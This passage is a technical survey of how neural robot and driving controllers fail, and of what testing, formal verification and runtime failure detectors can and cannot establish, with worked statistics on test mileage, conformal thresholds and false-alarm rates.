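*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), from the self-driving car company Waymo, also found that reinforcement learning helped most where the demonstrations were least useful. The researchers used more than 100,000 miles of urban driving to train one controller by imitation alone and another by imitation and reinforcement learning with simple rewards. They then sorted the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenes, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

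The 38% reduction is relative, so if imitation alone failed in 10 of 100 hard scenes, the combined method would fail in about six. That is a substantial improvement, but more than half of the failures remain. The result also doesn't show how reinforcement learning performs without human recordings, because both methods included imitation. Since it dates from 2022, it is better evidence for the general pattern than for the failure rate of a current driving system.

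### From test failures to real frequencies

None of these percentages is a failure rate for a machine in everyday use, because the researchers decided how often each change occurs. If situation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all runs and the controller fails in a share $f_i$ of those, its overall failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_i p_i f_i .$$

The experiments estimate $f_i$ for situations that someone chose to test. They do not measure $p_i$.

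For example, OpenVLA-OFT failed in about 40% of runs with a changed camera and in 14% with changed lighting. Suppose that in a warehouse the camera is out of place in one run in 1,000, while the lighting differs from the training data in 30% of runs. The camera would then cause a failure in about 0.04% of all runs and the lighting in about 4%, even though the failure rate in the benchmark was nearly three times as high with a changed camera.

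The overall scores have the same limitation. A score of 80% on LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 variations depends on how many of them involve the camera, the lighting and so on. LIBERO-Plus also used the results of four models to sort the variations by difficulty, and balanced the selection with earlier findings in mind. This is a reasonable way to build a demanding test, but a kitchen or a factory has a different mix of changes. The failure rate there could be lower because severe changes are rare, or higher because several changes occur together or something happens that nobody thought to test.

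For someone designing a monitor, the experiments are most useful as a guide to which failures are possible and what they look like.

### The two methods side by side

The table combines these results with the failures that the theory predicts. The rows for imitation and reinforcement learning show where each failure is most typical, but a controller trained with both can have any of them.

| Method | Cause of failure | Outward sign | What reduces it | What remains |
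|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Compounding error | The machine drifts further and further from the usual path | Demonstrations with corrections, expert labels on the controller's own states, action chunks on stable machines | Disturbances larger than those in the data, and machines that amplify small errors |
| Imitation | Causal confusion | The machine reacts late, or repeats its last action for no good reason | Hiding misleading inputs, or trying out different selections of inputs | Misleading cues that nobody has noticed |
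| Imitation | Memorised positions and scenes | The arm moves smoothly to where the object used to be, or fetches the usual object despite a new instruction | Varied layouts, and instructions that the scene alone does not give away | Layouts and combinations of changes outside the training range |
| Reinforcement learning | Wrong goal with the same training reward | The machine works competently towards the wrong result | Training situations in which the two goals earn different rewards | Goals that still coincide in every training situation |
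| Reinforcement learning | Exploited simulator errors | High scores in simulation, but collisions or excessive force on the real machine | Data from the real machine, and limits on departures from demonstrated actions | Physical effects that the simulator cannot represent |
| Reinforcement learning | States that training never reached | Good performance until an unusual event, such as a collision, and then no sensible recovery | Starting practice runs from a wider range of states | Events that the designers did not include |
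| Both | Changes in the camera, lighting or surroundings | Missed grasps or wrong steering, sometimes from the first moment | Practice with the same kind of change, or a second camera | New kinds of change |

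## Testing and formal proof before deployment: what they can rule out

Before releasing a controller, engineers can go beyond benchmarks by testing it in the conditions where it will work, or by proving that it stays safe when started from any state in a given set. If they find a fault, they can retrain the controller before release, whereas a monitor can only react when the fault appears, perhaps with only seconds to act.

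Once failures are rare enough, a monitor may do more harm than good. Suppose a controller fails once in a million runs, and a monitor catches every failure but also stops one in 1,000 good runs. The monitor then interrupts about 1,000 good runs for each failure it prevents. The case for relying on testing and proof before deployment therefore depends on whether they can show that failures are this rare.

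### The rule of three

Suppose that a controller fails with the same probability $p$ in every run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After seeing $n$ such runs, an engineer can reject any value of $p$ that would have made this result very unlikely, say with a chance below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

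For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$. This result, called the rule of three, means that after $n$ runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

Engineers need about three million runs without a failure to show that a controller fails in fewer than one run in a million. If each run takes a minute, that is 5.7 years of continuous work for one robot arm, or three weeks for 100 arms. If one run fails, they need about 4.7 million runs in total, and if two fail, about 6.3 million.

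The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the three million runs take place in 300 kitchens, and the controller either works in a given kitchen or doesn't. The effective sample is then 300, and a perfect record shows only that the controller fails in fewer than 1% of kitchens.

Test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Suppose all the test runs are in clear weather, but one run in 1,000 will be foggy in use, and the controller fails in half of the foggy runs. Its failure rate is then one in 2,000, which is 500 times the limit the test seemed to establish. A simulator could complete three million runs much faster, but the limit would then apply to the simulated machine, and by the simulation lemma the real one can do far worse.

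### How many miles a self-driving car needs

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, using human drivers in the United States in 2013 as the benchmark. The table gives the miles self-driving cars would have to drive, at 95% confidence.

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
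|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from applying the rule of three to the death rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

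Commercial robotaxi fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars. At the same mileage per car, a fleet of 3,000 would drive 657 million miles a year. It would pass 275 million miles in five months, but 11 billion would still take 17 years. Real taxis would take longer because they stop to charge and wait for passengers.

The required mileage is also much lower if the cars are far safer than people. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that the estimates by RAND and the companies Mobileye and Volvo all use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This cannot be right, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The Poisson distribution, which suits counts of rare events, gives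 about 580 million miles, which 3,000 cars could cover in roughly a year.

The mileage argument is weaker than it was in 2016, but a fleet that covers hundreds of millions of miles is already in service, so its record can't justify the original release. Software updates also make the record harder to use. If the 3,000 cars receive new software every two months, each version covers about 110 million miles. Even if no one dies, the upper limit on that version's death rate is 2.7 per 100 million miles, two and a half times the human rate. Discarding all earlier evidence after a change to the passenger display would be too strict, but a retrained driving network can behave differently in any situation.

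A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. The contributor's group instead asks by how much driving increases the confidence engineers already had. Suppose a car either has no dangerous flaw or has one that causes a death every 100 million miles on average. Engineers who start out 90% confident that there is no flaw can be about 96% confident after 100 million miles without a death. If they start at 50%, their confidence rises only to 73% after the same mileage. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove this way.

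### What closed-loop verification computes

A formal proof can supply some of that initial confidence because it covers every state in a set, not just a sample. Open-loop verification examines the network alone and proves, for instance, that every input in a given range produces an output in a given range. Closed-loop verification examines the network together with a model of the machine. A program starts from a set of possible initial states, computes the states the machine could reach at each later step, and checks that none is unsafe.

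Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of the machine as

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\delta\,\big(F(x_t)+B\,u(x_t)+\epsilon_t\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $\delta$ the step length, $F$ the machine's own motion, $u$ the neural controller, $B$ the effect of its commands, and $\epsilon_t$ a disturbance of limited size. The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so the program computes a simpler set that contains it, such as a box. If none of the boxes contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the whole period. If a box contains one, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may never reach that part of the box.

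A verification program can fail to prove that a safe controller is safe if the boxes it uses to bound the state are too loose. Suppose the state is a deviation $x$ between −1 and 1, and the controller adds the command $-0.5x$ at each step, which halves the deviation. A program that bounds the two terms separately adds the range from −1 to 1 to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its box extends from about −58 to 58, although the true deviation is at most 0.001 in magnitude. Better programs track the command's dependence on $x$. They also split an inconclusive box into smaller ones and check each separately.

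One published proof concerns adaptive cruise control. The car in front starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, travelling at about 32 metres per second, and begins to brake. A network with five layers of 20 units controls the car behind, which starts at about 30 metres per second. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the start. Akinwande and colleagues' program took half a second to prove this for a five-second period divided into 50 steps. The result covers every combination of distances and speeds in the starting set, whereas test drives can only sample them.

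### The scale that proofs have reached

The cruise-control task comes from a set of 12 that researchers use to compare verification programs. As far as anyone knows, the required property holds in eight of them. Akinwande and colleagues proved it in six of those eight.

| Task | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | Period | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 s | 0.5 s |
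| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 of 100 | 20 s | 0.7 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 | 3 s | 3.5 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | 79 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 106 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 865 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | Inconclusive |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | Inconclusive |

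None of the five other programs in the comparison solved the last two tasks either. The two navigation controllers are the same size, but one took eight times as long to verify, so engineers can train a network in ways that make it easier to verify. In the other four tasks, sampled runs indicated that the controller violates its specification, which is useful to know before release.

Open-loop verification can handle larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark in which programs must decide whether small changes to the pixels can change the label given by an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Another benchmark uses vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Its organisers shrank them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, so they classify only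 about 60% of images correctly. The robot controller OpenVLA has about 50 times as many parameters as the 138-million-parameter classifier.

Even a finished proof can be wrong if the verifier that produced it has a bug. The competition for neural network verifiers deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and one benchmark is designed to test the verifiers themselves. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network rounds its numbers when it runs, so a result very close to the limit can change with the hardware or software.

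### Cameras and imperfect models

A controller that steers from camera images is harder to verify than its size alone suggests, because the proof needs a model of how each state of the world turns into an image, and nobody has an exact one.

One workaround is to train a second network that generates images. Akinwande and colleagues apply this to an emergency brake, building on work by Cai, Fan and Bak. The state is the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. A generator produces an image from the distance and four small random numbers, and the controller turns the image and the speed into a braking force. Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For 3,868 of them, they neither proved safety nor found a crash in simulation.

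The new method settled 1,116 of these cells and left 2,752, more than a quarter of the whole range. Nearly all of the progress seems to have come from a physical argument. If drag alone would slow the car enough to avoid the obstacle, the car is safe whatever the network does. This argument settled 1,105 cells without any analysis of the network.

Proofs of this kind cover only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training images contained no fog, the proof doesn't cover fog, and the controller could still brake too late on a foggy road.

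Model error also limits proofs about controllers that don't use cameras. In one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, a small network approximates the motion of a drone, and the programs verify the controller against this approximation. Akinwande and colleagues replace continuous motion with separate time steps, so their cruise-control proof doesn't cover the moments between steps. A proof can allow for such errors by including a disturbance large enough to cover them, which requires establishing how large the errors can get. The disturbance also enlarges the sets of reachable states, so more results are inconclusive.

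### Certificates

The cruise-control proof ends after five seconds. A certificate can extend a proof to unlimited time. It is a function that assigns a number to every state and has properties from which safety or success follows. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use two common types. For safety they use a barrier function $\mathcal{B}$, which has to satisfy three conditions:

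$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{B}(x)&\ge 0 &&\text{at every initial state,}\\
\mathcal{B}(x)&<0 &&\text{at every unsafe state,}\\
\frac{d\mathcal{B}}{dt}+\mathcal{B}(x)&\ge 0 &&\text{wherever }\mathcal{B}(x)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Under the last condition, the closer $\mathcal{B}$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may decrease, so it stays at or above $\mathcal{B}(x_0)e^{-t}$ and never becomes negative. A machine that starts in an initial state $x_0$ therefore never reaches an unsafe one.

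Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a machine settles at its goal. The function is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path, like the energy of a marble rolling to rest in a bowl.

A controller can violate a condition and still be safe. Suppose a robot is moving toward a wall, with $d$ its current distance from the wall, and take $\mathcal{B}=d$. If its speed is always $0.5d$ per second, the third condition holds because $-0.5d+d$ is positive. If its speed is always $2d$ per second, the condition fails, but the robot still slows down as it approaches and never touches the wall. In that case $\mathcal{B}=d$ doesn't prove that the robot is safe, though another function might.

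For complicated machines, engineers can train a second network alongside the controller to serve as the certificate. The training program samples states and penalises both networks wherever a condition fails. A low penalty on the samples does not prove that the conditions hold at the states between them, so a verifier still has to check the conditions everywhere. The certificate networks in VNN-COMP 2026 have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Safety filters also use barrier functions to correct a controller's commands during operation.

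### Using violations to repair a controller

Checking the conditions everywhere requires a model of the system. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger study the case where engineers can run the system but don't know its equations.

1. Engineers start with a controller and a certificate that another method has already trained.
2. They run the system many times. At each observed state, a monitor checks whether the state is unsafe or violates one of the certificate's conditions. It estimates $d\mathcal{B}/dt$ from the change in $\mathcal{B}$ between two observations.
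3. The training program adds the flagged states to its data and retrains both networks.

The test used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original controller kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining with a simple monitor that flagged only unsafe states raised this to 96.61%. Retraining with a monitor that also checked the certificate raised it to 99.13%, although this monitor flagged fewer states (548 against 878). This is probably because a certificate condition can fail before the drone enters an unsafe state, so the retraining data include the approach to a collision as well as the collision itself.

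A drone that is safe 99.13% of the time still spends about one second of a two-minute flight in an unsafe state, down from seven. The repaired certificate also violated its third condition about 9% of the time, so it doesn't prove that the drone is safe. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger state that the repair carries no guarantee and could in principle make a controller worse, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the repair for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

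A second version of the monitor estimates how soon the drone could reach an unsafe state or violate a condition, given a limit on its acceleration. In the example runs, the certificate-based warning came before the one based on unsafe states. This suggests that a certificate too weak for a proof may still be useful as an alarm, but the experiment did not measure how many collisions such an alarm would prevent.

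### When the assumptions fail

Let $A$ stand for all the assumptions of a proof, including the starting set, the model and the limits on disturbances. If the proof is correct and covers every kind of failure that matters, a failure can occur only when $A$ is false:

$$P(\text{failure})\le P(A\text{ is false}).$$

If one run in 10,000 involves a heavier load than the robot's model allows, and the other assumptions always hold, the proof guarantees a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. The actual rate may be much lower, since the robot may carry many of these loads without trouble.

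Engineers would again need three million runs to show by testing that the assumptions fail in fewer than one run in a million. The proof still helps because loads, wind and road friction mostly don't depend on the controller, so engineers can use existing records of them. These records remain valid after a software update, so engineers only have to repeat the proof, whereas the miles a car drove before the update may no longer count as evidence.

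Engineers can check some assumptions before release, such as the software version and the strength of the motors, but others depend on what happens afterwards. The cruise-control proof assumes that the car in front brakes at about 2 metres per second squared, while an emergency stop on a dry road can reach about 8. No work before release can prevent the driver in front from braking that hard. However, a radar can measure the braking when it happens, and a monitor can compare the measurement with the limit in the proof without evaluating the neural network. This kind of check can still miss some violations. For example, a car with a single distance sensor may be unable to detect that the sensor is wrong.

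A proof can make a monitor unnecessary if the proof's assumptions hold by construction. In the 1,105 cells where drag alone keeps the car from hitting the obstacle, the car is safe whatever the network outputs, so monitoring the network there can't prevent a collision. A robot arm behind a fence, with motors too weak to damage anything within its reach, is a similar example. In both cases the assumptions rest on physical limits, which unfamiliar weather or objects don't change. Proofs about larger neural controllers could meet the same standard if the starting set included every state the machine can reach and the bounds on the model's error were well founded. Nothing in the published comparisons comes close to that standard for a camera-based robot in a home or a car on a public road.

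Testing can also be enough when failures do little harm. Suppose a missed grasp only requires another attempt, and 3,000 representative runs without a failure indicate a failure rate below about 0.1%. A monitor that wrongly stops 1% of good runs would then waste more time than it could save.

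## Experiments on failure detectors: what monitors catch and miss

Since 2024, several research groups have measured how well monitors detect failures, mostly on robot arms with controllers trained by imitation. They let a controller attempt a task many times, often under changed conditions, and compare the monitor's alarms with the outcomes. The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it does.

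### What a detector can measure

Most detectors compute a score at every step, a single number that should rise when the controller is about to fail.

Some scores measure how unfamiliar the observations are. Pomerleau's version for ALVINN checked how well the network could redraw the camera image. A newer method, random network distillation, adds two networks alongside the controller. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change. The predictor $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce the target's output on observations $O$ from successful runs, and the score is the remaining difference:

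$$s(O)=\|f_\theta(O)-g(O)\|.$$

The predictor has learned to match the target only on familiar observations, so the difference between the two networks' outputs is usually larger on unfamiliar ones.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, propose a different measure of unfamiliarity for their detector FAIL-Detect. They train a network to transform observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. An unusual observation tends to end up far from zero, and its score is the squared distance. They avoid training on failures because failures vary widely and are laborious to collect; one earlier project needed about 2,000 runs for its failure classifier.

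A detector can also look at the planned actions. Suppose a controller plans 16 actions, carries out eight and then plans again. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this in a monitor called Sentinel. At each planning step they sample many possible plans, measure the statistical distance $D$ between the old and new sets where they overlap, and add up the distances over the run:

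$$\eta_t=\sum_{i<t} D(\text{old plans at step } i,\ \text{new plans at step } i+1).$$

A robot builds up a high total if it keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but not if it steadily puts a cup in the wrong place, because its plans are then consistent.

Sentinel therefore also monitors progress on the task. It sends a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model outputs "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o, the model used in 2024, took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that is merely stuck rarely needs to be stopped immediately. Sentinel stops the robot if either monitor raises an alarm. In their tests, it detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either monitor alone.

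The fourth option is to train a classifier on past failures. *SAFE* (2025) trained a detector that estimates how likely a run is to fail from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. The detector learned from successful and failed runs of some tasks and was tested on others, with OpenVLA and two versions of π0. It outperformed the detectors it was compared with, which suggests that failures on different tasks look somewhat alike inside these models. Such a classifier can detect failures in which nothing looks unusual, but only if its training data contained something similar.

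### How FIPER works

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, October 2025) introduced FIPER, which combines an observation score with an action score.

1. Engineers collect successful runs of the trained controller, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.
2. They train a predictor for random network distillation on these runs. Its input is the controller's own compressed description of the camera image, so the score mostly reflects features that the controller uses.
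3. During operation, FIPER computes the observation score at each planning step. It also samples between 30 and 256 possible action sequences and measures how scattered they are.
4. It adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm.
5. It raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time.

The measure of scatter is entropy. For each future step $i$ in the planned sequence, FIPER divides the space around the gripper into cells and counts the share $p_c^i$ of sampled positions that fall in cell $c$. The score for a sequence of $H$ actions is

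$$s_{\text{ACE}}=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\Big(-\sum_c p_c^i\log_2 p_c^i\Big).$$

Suppose the controller samples 32 sequences, and at some future step 16 of them go to a cell to the left of an object and 16 to a cell to the right. The entropy for that step is 1 bit. If all 32 positions fall in different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. The variance could be higher in the first case, even though the controller has two clear options there and no clear plan in the second.

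Römer and colleagues require both scores to be high because each gives false alarms on its own. A controller may handle a block of an unfamiliar size well, and it may hesitate briefly in a run that still succeeds.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

All of these detectors need a threshold, and most of them set it by conformal calibration. Engineers take $M$ successful runs and record the highest score in each. They sort these $M$ values and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where

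$$k=\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

and $\delta$ is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $M+1$ runs. The probability that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most

$$\frac{M+1-k}{M+1}\le\delta .$$

With 19 runs and $\delta=5\%$, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the highest score in any run. A new run exceeds it only if it has the highest score of all 20, and the probability of that is one in 20. Fewer than 19 runs cannot support a 5% guarantee. The 10 runs that FIPER had for each real task support a guarantee of about 9% at best.

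It is important to calibrate the threshold on the highest score of each run, because if engineers allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm at every step, a run of 50 independent steps would have a 92% chance of at least one. They can still vary the threshold over time, for instance by adding a margin to the average score at each step, as long as they calibrate the margin on each run's largest deviation from that average.

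The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 runs, about one set in seven produces a detector whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

The bound on false alarms applies only to successful runs in the same conditions as the calibration runs. If those runs took place in clear weather, a car that still drives well in fog may trigger the alarm on every trip without violating the bound. The calculation uses no failed runs, so it does not limit missed failures. Random scores would satisfy the same bound while detecting about 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that any guarantee about detection would require data on failures.

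FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores cross their thresholds. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\delta$, but FIPER misses every failure that either score misses. A detector that raises an alarm when either of two scores crosses its threshold catches more failures, but the bound on its false-alarm rate doubles to $2\delta$. In Sentinel, the bound covers only the comparison of plans, because the vision-language model has no calibrated threshold.

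### What FIPER detected

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. They provoked failures by changing, for example, the block size, the target position or how the rope lay. The last column gives the average time of correct alarms as a share of the maximum run time.

| Task | Test runs | Failures detected | Good runs wrongly flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks into boxes (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 0.32 |
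| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 0.28 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object into place (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 0.32 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 0.27 |
| Average | – | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |

The paper's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of good runs left alone. FIPER scored 78%, the best of the methods compared, but the average doesn't show that it interrupts 35% of good runs, a false-alarm rate few factories would accept.

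FIPER's false alarm rate exceeds the level chosen in calibration for two reasons. The results in the table use a simple threshold that treats each step separately, which the guarantee does not cover. The tests also include many successful runs under conditions that differ from those in the calibration runs. With a properly calibrated threshold that varies over time, false alarms fall to 16%, still well above the 5.5% that the chosen settings allow on average. Detection also falls, to 72%, and the average alarm comes 47% of the way through the run instead of 30%.

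Requiring both scores to be high makes a large difference. With the simple threshold, raising an alarm when either score was high would have caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the good runs.

For every method, Römer and colleagues chose the window length and type of threshold that gave the best average result on these same tests. This treats the methods equally, but it probably makes all their results somewhat better than they would be on new tasks. Each real task had only 20 test runs, so the perfect detection rates on those tasks are based on ten failures or fewer.

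### A detector for surgical robots

Images that look normal individually can form an abnormal sequence, as when a gripper lifts but the needle stays on the table. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such cases. It uses a world model, a network that learns how the camera image changes in response to the robot's commands. Given four recent images and the next four commands, the model learns which images normally follow. The detector's score measures how far the actual image is from those expected images, using the same kind of transformation into noise as FAIL-Detect.

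The experiments tested the detector on two simulated tasks and two tasks in which a physical da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot, worked on synthetic tissue. The test set had 320 failed runs, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful runs. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 306 of the failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms on two of the successful runs (2.5%). With a fixed camera, it caught 46.2% of the failures and raised no false alarms.

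These are the best figures among the detectors considered here, but the researchers induced 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open or painting drops of blood over the image. The detector caught 98.7% of the induced failures and 87.8% of those that the controller produced by itself. Two false alarms in 80 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.7% and 9%. When the researchers retrained the detector from different random starting points, it caught an average of 93.4% of failures, with an average false alarm rate of 4.7%.

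The same world model did far worse with other scores. With the wrist camera, its prediction error caught 19.7% of failures, and its uncertainty about the next image caught 4.1%. A network's uncertainty can evidently be low even when a run is failing. Removing the robot's commands from the input lowered the original score's detection rate to 83.4%, so the images alone contained much of the information.

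### The same signals in different tests

Huang et al. and Römer et al. both included versions of earlier detectors in their comparisons. The table gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. The rates from Huang et al. are for the wrist camera, except for action entropy, which does not depend on the camera view.

| Signal | Römer and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations, random network distillation | 89% / 55% | 42.2% / 2.5% |
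| Unfamiliar observations, FAIL-Detect's score | 55% / 16% | 61.9% / 2.5% |
| Scattered actions, FIPER's entropy score | 92% / 44% | 29.4% / 0% |
| Inconsistent plans, Sentinel's score | 52% / 17% | – |
| Task progress, vision-language model | – | 17.8% / 16.2% |
| Both of FIPER's scores together | 92% / 35% | – |
| Unusual response to commands, world model | – | 95.6% / 2.5% |

FIPER's entropy score detected 92% of failures in one study and 29.4% in the other. Part of the gap comes from the threshold. When Huang and colleagues chose thresholds afterwards to allow up to 5% false alarms on each task, the score's detection rate rose to 54.1%. The tasks and controllers also differed, and researchers who adapt a rival method may not find its best settings.

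Each group's detector did best overall in its own tests. Xu and colleagues reported that FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate than earlier methods, including Sentinel's, and both later groups reported beating FAIL-Detect's score. These results may reflect real progress, the effort each group put into its own method, or both. Only an independent comparison on new tasks could separate the two.

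Neither study tested the whole Sentinel monitor, so the low figures for Sentinel's ideas may not hold for the full system. Römer and colleagues left out the vision-language model because it cannot give an early warning. Huang and colleagues used a fairly small one, with eight billion parameters, and gave it one image per second. A larger model might follow the task better.

Römer and colleagues also found a weakness in adding up a score over a whole run, as Agia and colleagues do. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so their totals grow larger even if nothing unusual happens at any one step. In such cases the detector partly measures elapsed time, which is useful for stopping a robot that will never finish but gives no warning of a collision.

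### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

Failures are common in these experiments because researchers need enough of them to measure detection. In FIPER's stacking task, 58% of the test runs failed, and about three quarters of the alarms were correct. A controller in commercial use would have to fail far less often, and the share of alarms that are correct depends on the failure rate.

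Take a detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs, and suppose that one run in 1,000 fails. In 100,000 runs there are 100 failures, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900 runs, which is 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. In general, with failure rate $p$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,p}{d\,p+f\,(1-p)}.$$

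| Failure rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% |

If a controller failed once in 1,000 runs, about 3.7% of the surgical detector's alarms and about 0.3% of FIPER's would signal real failures, based on their published rates. As a controller improves, a smaller share of alarms are real, even if the detector stays the same.

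For half the alarms to be real at that failure rate, the detector could flag at most about 0.09% of successful runs. By the conformal calibration formula, guaranteeing that limit requires at least 1,100 successful runs, but the studies used 10 to 50 per task. Engineers can collect enough runs from a robot that repeats one task all day, but they would have to collect new ones whenever the conditions or the controller changed. A stricter threshold would also miss more failures.

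A detector can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. In the example, it prevents up to 90 failures and causes 4,995 interruptions, about 55 for each failure. It is worth slowing a car down 55 times to avoid one crash, but not calling a worker 55 times to save one dropped parcel. Römer and colleagues would likewise accept more false alarms in surgical assistance in return for earlier warnings, but fewer in logistics, where someone has to check each one by hand.

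The figure of 90 prevented failures also assumes that staff keep responding to alarms of which 98 in 100 are false.

### Failures that look normal

A detector reduces a camera image or a plan to a single score, so very different situations can have the same score. Someone who knows the detector can look for a situation that the controller handles badly but that still has a normal score. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) state in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* that an adversary with no restrictions can choose a change that evades any detector, but they consider such changes unlikely in practice. That assumption is reasonable for nightfall or a worn camera, which nobody chooses in order to defeat the monitor, but much less reasonable for a machine that someone wants to sabotage.

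Detectors can also miss ordinary faults. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the camera froze and kept sending the same picture. The picture itself was normal, so with the wrist camera, FAIL-Detect's score caught one of ten such failures and random network distillation caught none. Action entropy also caught none. The world model caught nine, because the image should have changed when the arm moved. Huang and colleagues note that a simple check for repeated images may be enough to catch this fault, without a learned detector.

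A controller can be confident and wrong on familiar inputs. Like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, a robot may carry out the wrong task smoothly, with ordinary images, consistent plans and the expected response to every command. FIPER would miss this failure because it raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are scattered. Römer and colleagues take the 91% detection rate in one of their comparisons as evidence that most failures show both signs. But they provoked most of the failures by changing objects and positions, which tends to produce unfamiliar observations, so the share of failures with both signs could be lower in ordinary use.

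As with the coin, catching such errors requires measuring the result separately. Sentinel's progress check attempts this from video, and in some settings a cheap sensor is enough. For example, a scale under a parcel chute can detect whether the parcel arrived, however confident the controller was.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm is useful only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{respond}}<t_{\text{damage}},$$

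where all three times count from the moment things start to go wrong. $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time until the alarm, $t_{\text{respond}}$ is how long the response then takes to work, and $t_{\text{damage}}$ is when the harm occurs. Most published results do not report all three. FIPER's average alarm at 0.30 of the longest permitted run sounds early, but the figure does not show whether the chair had already jammed.

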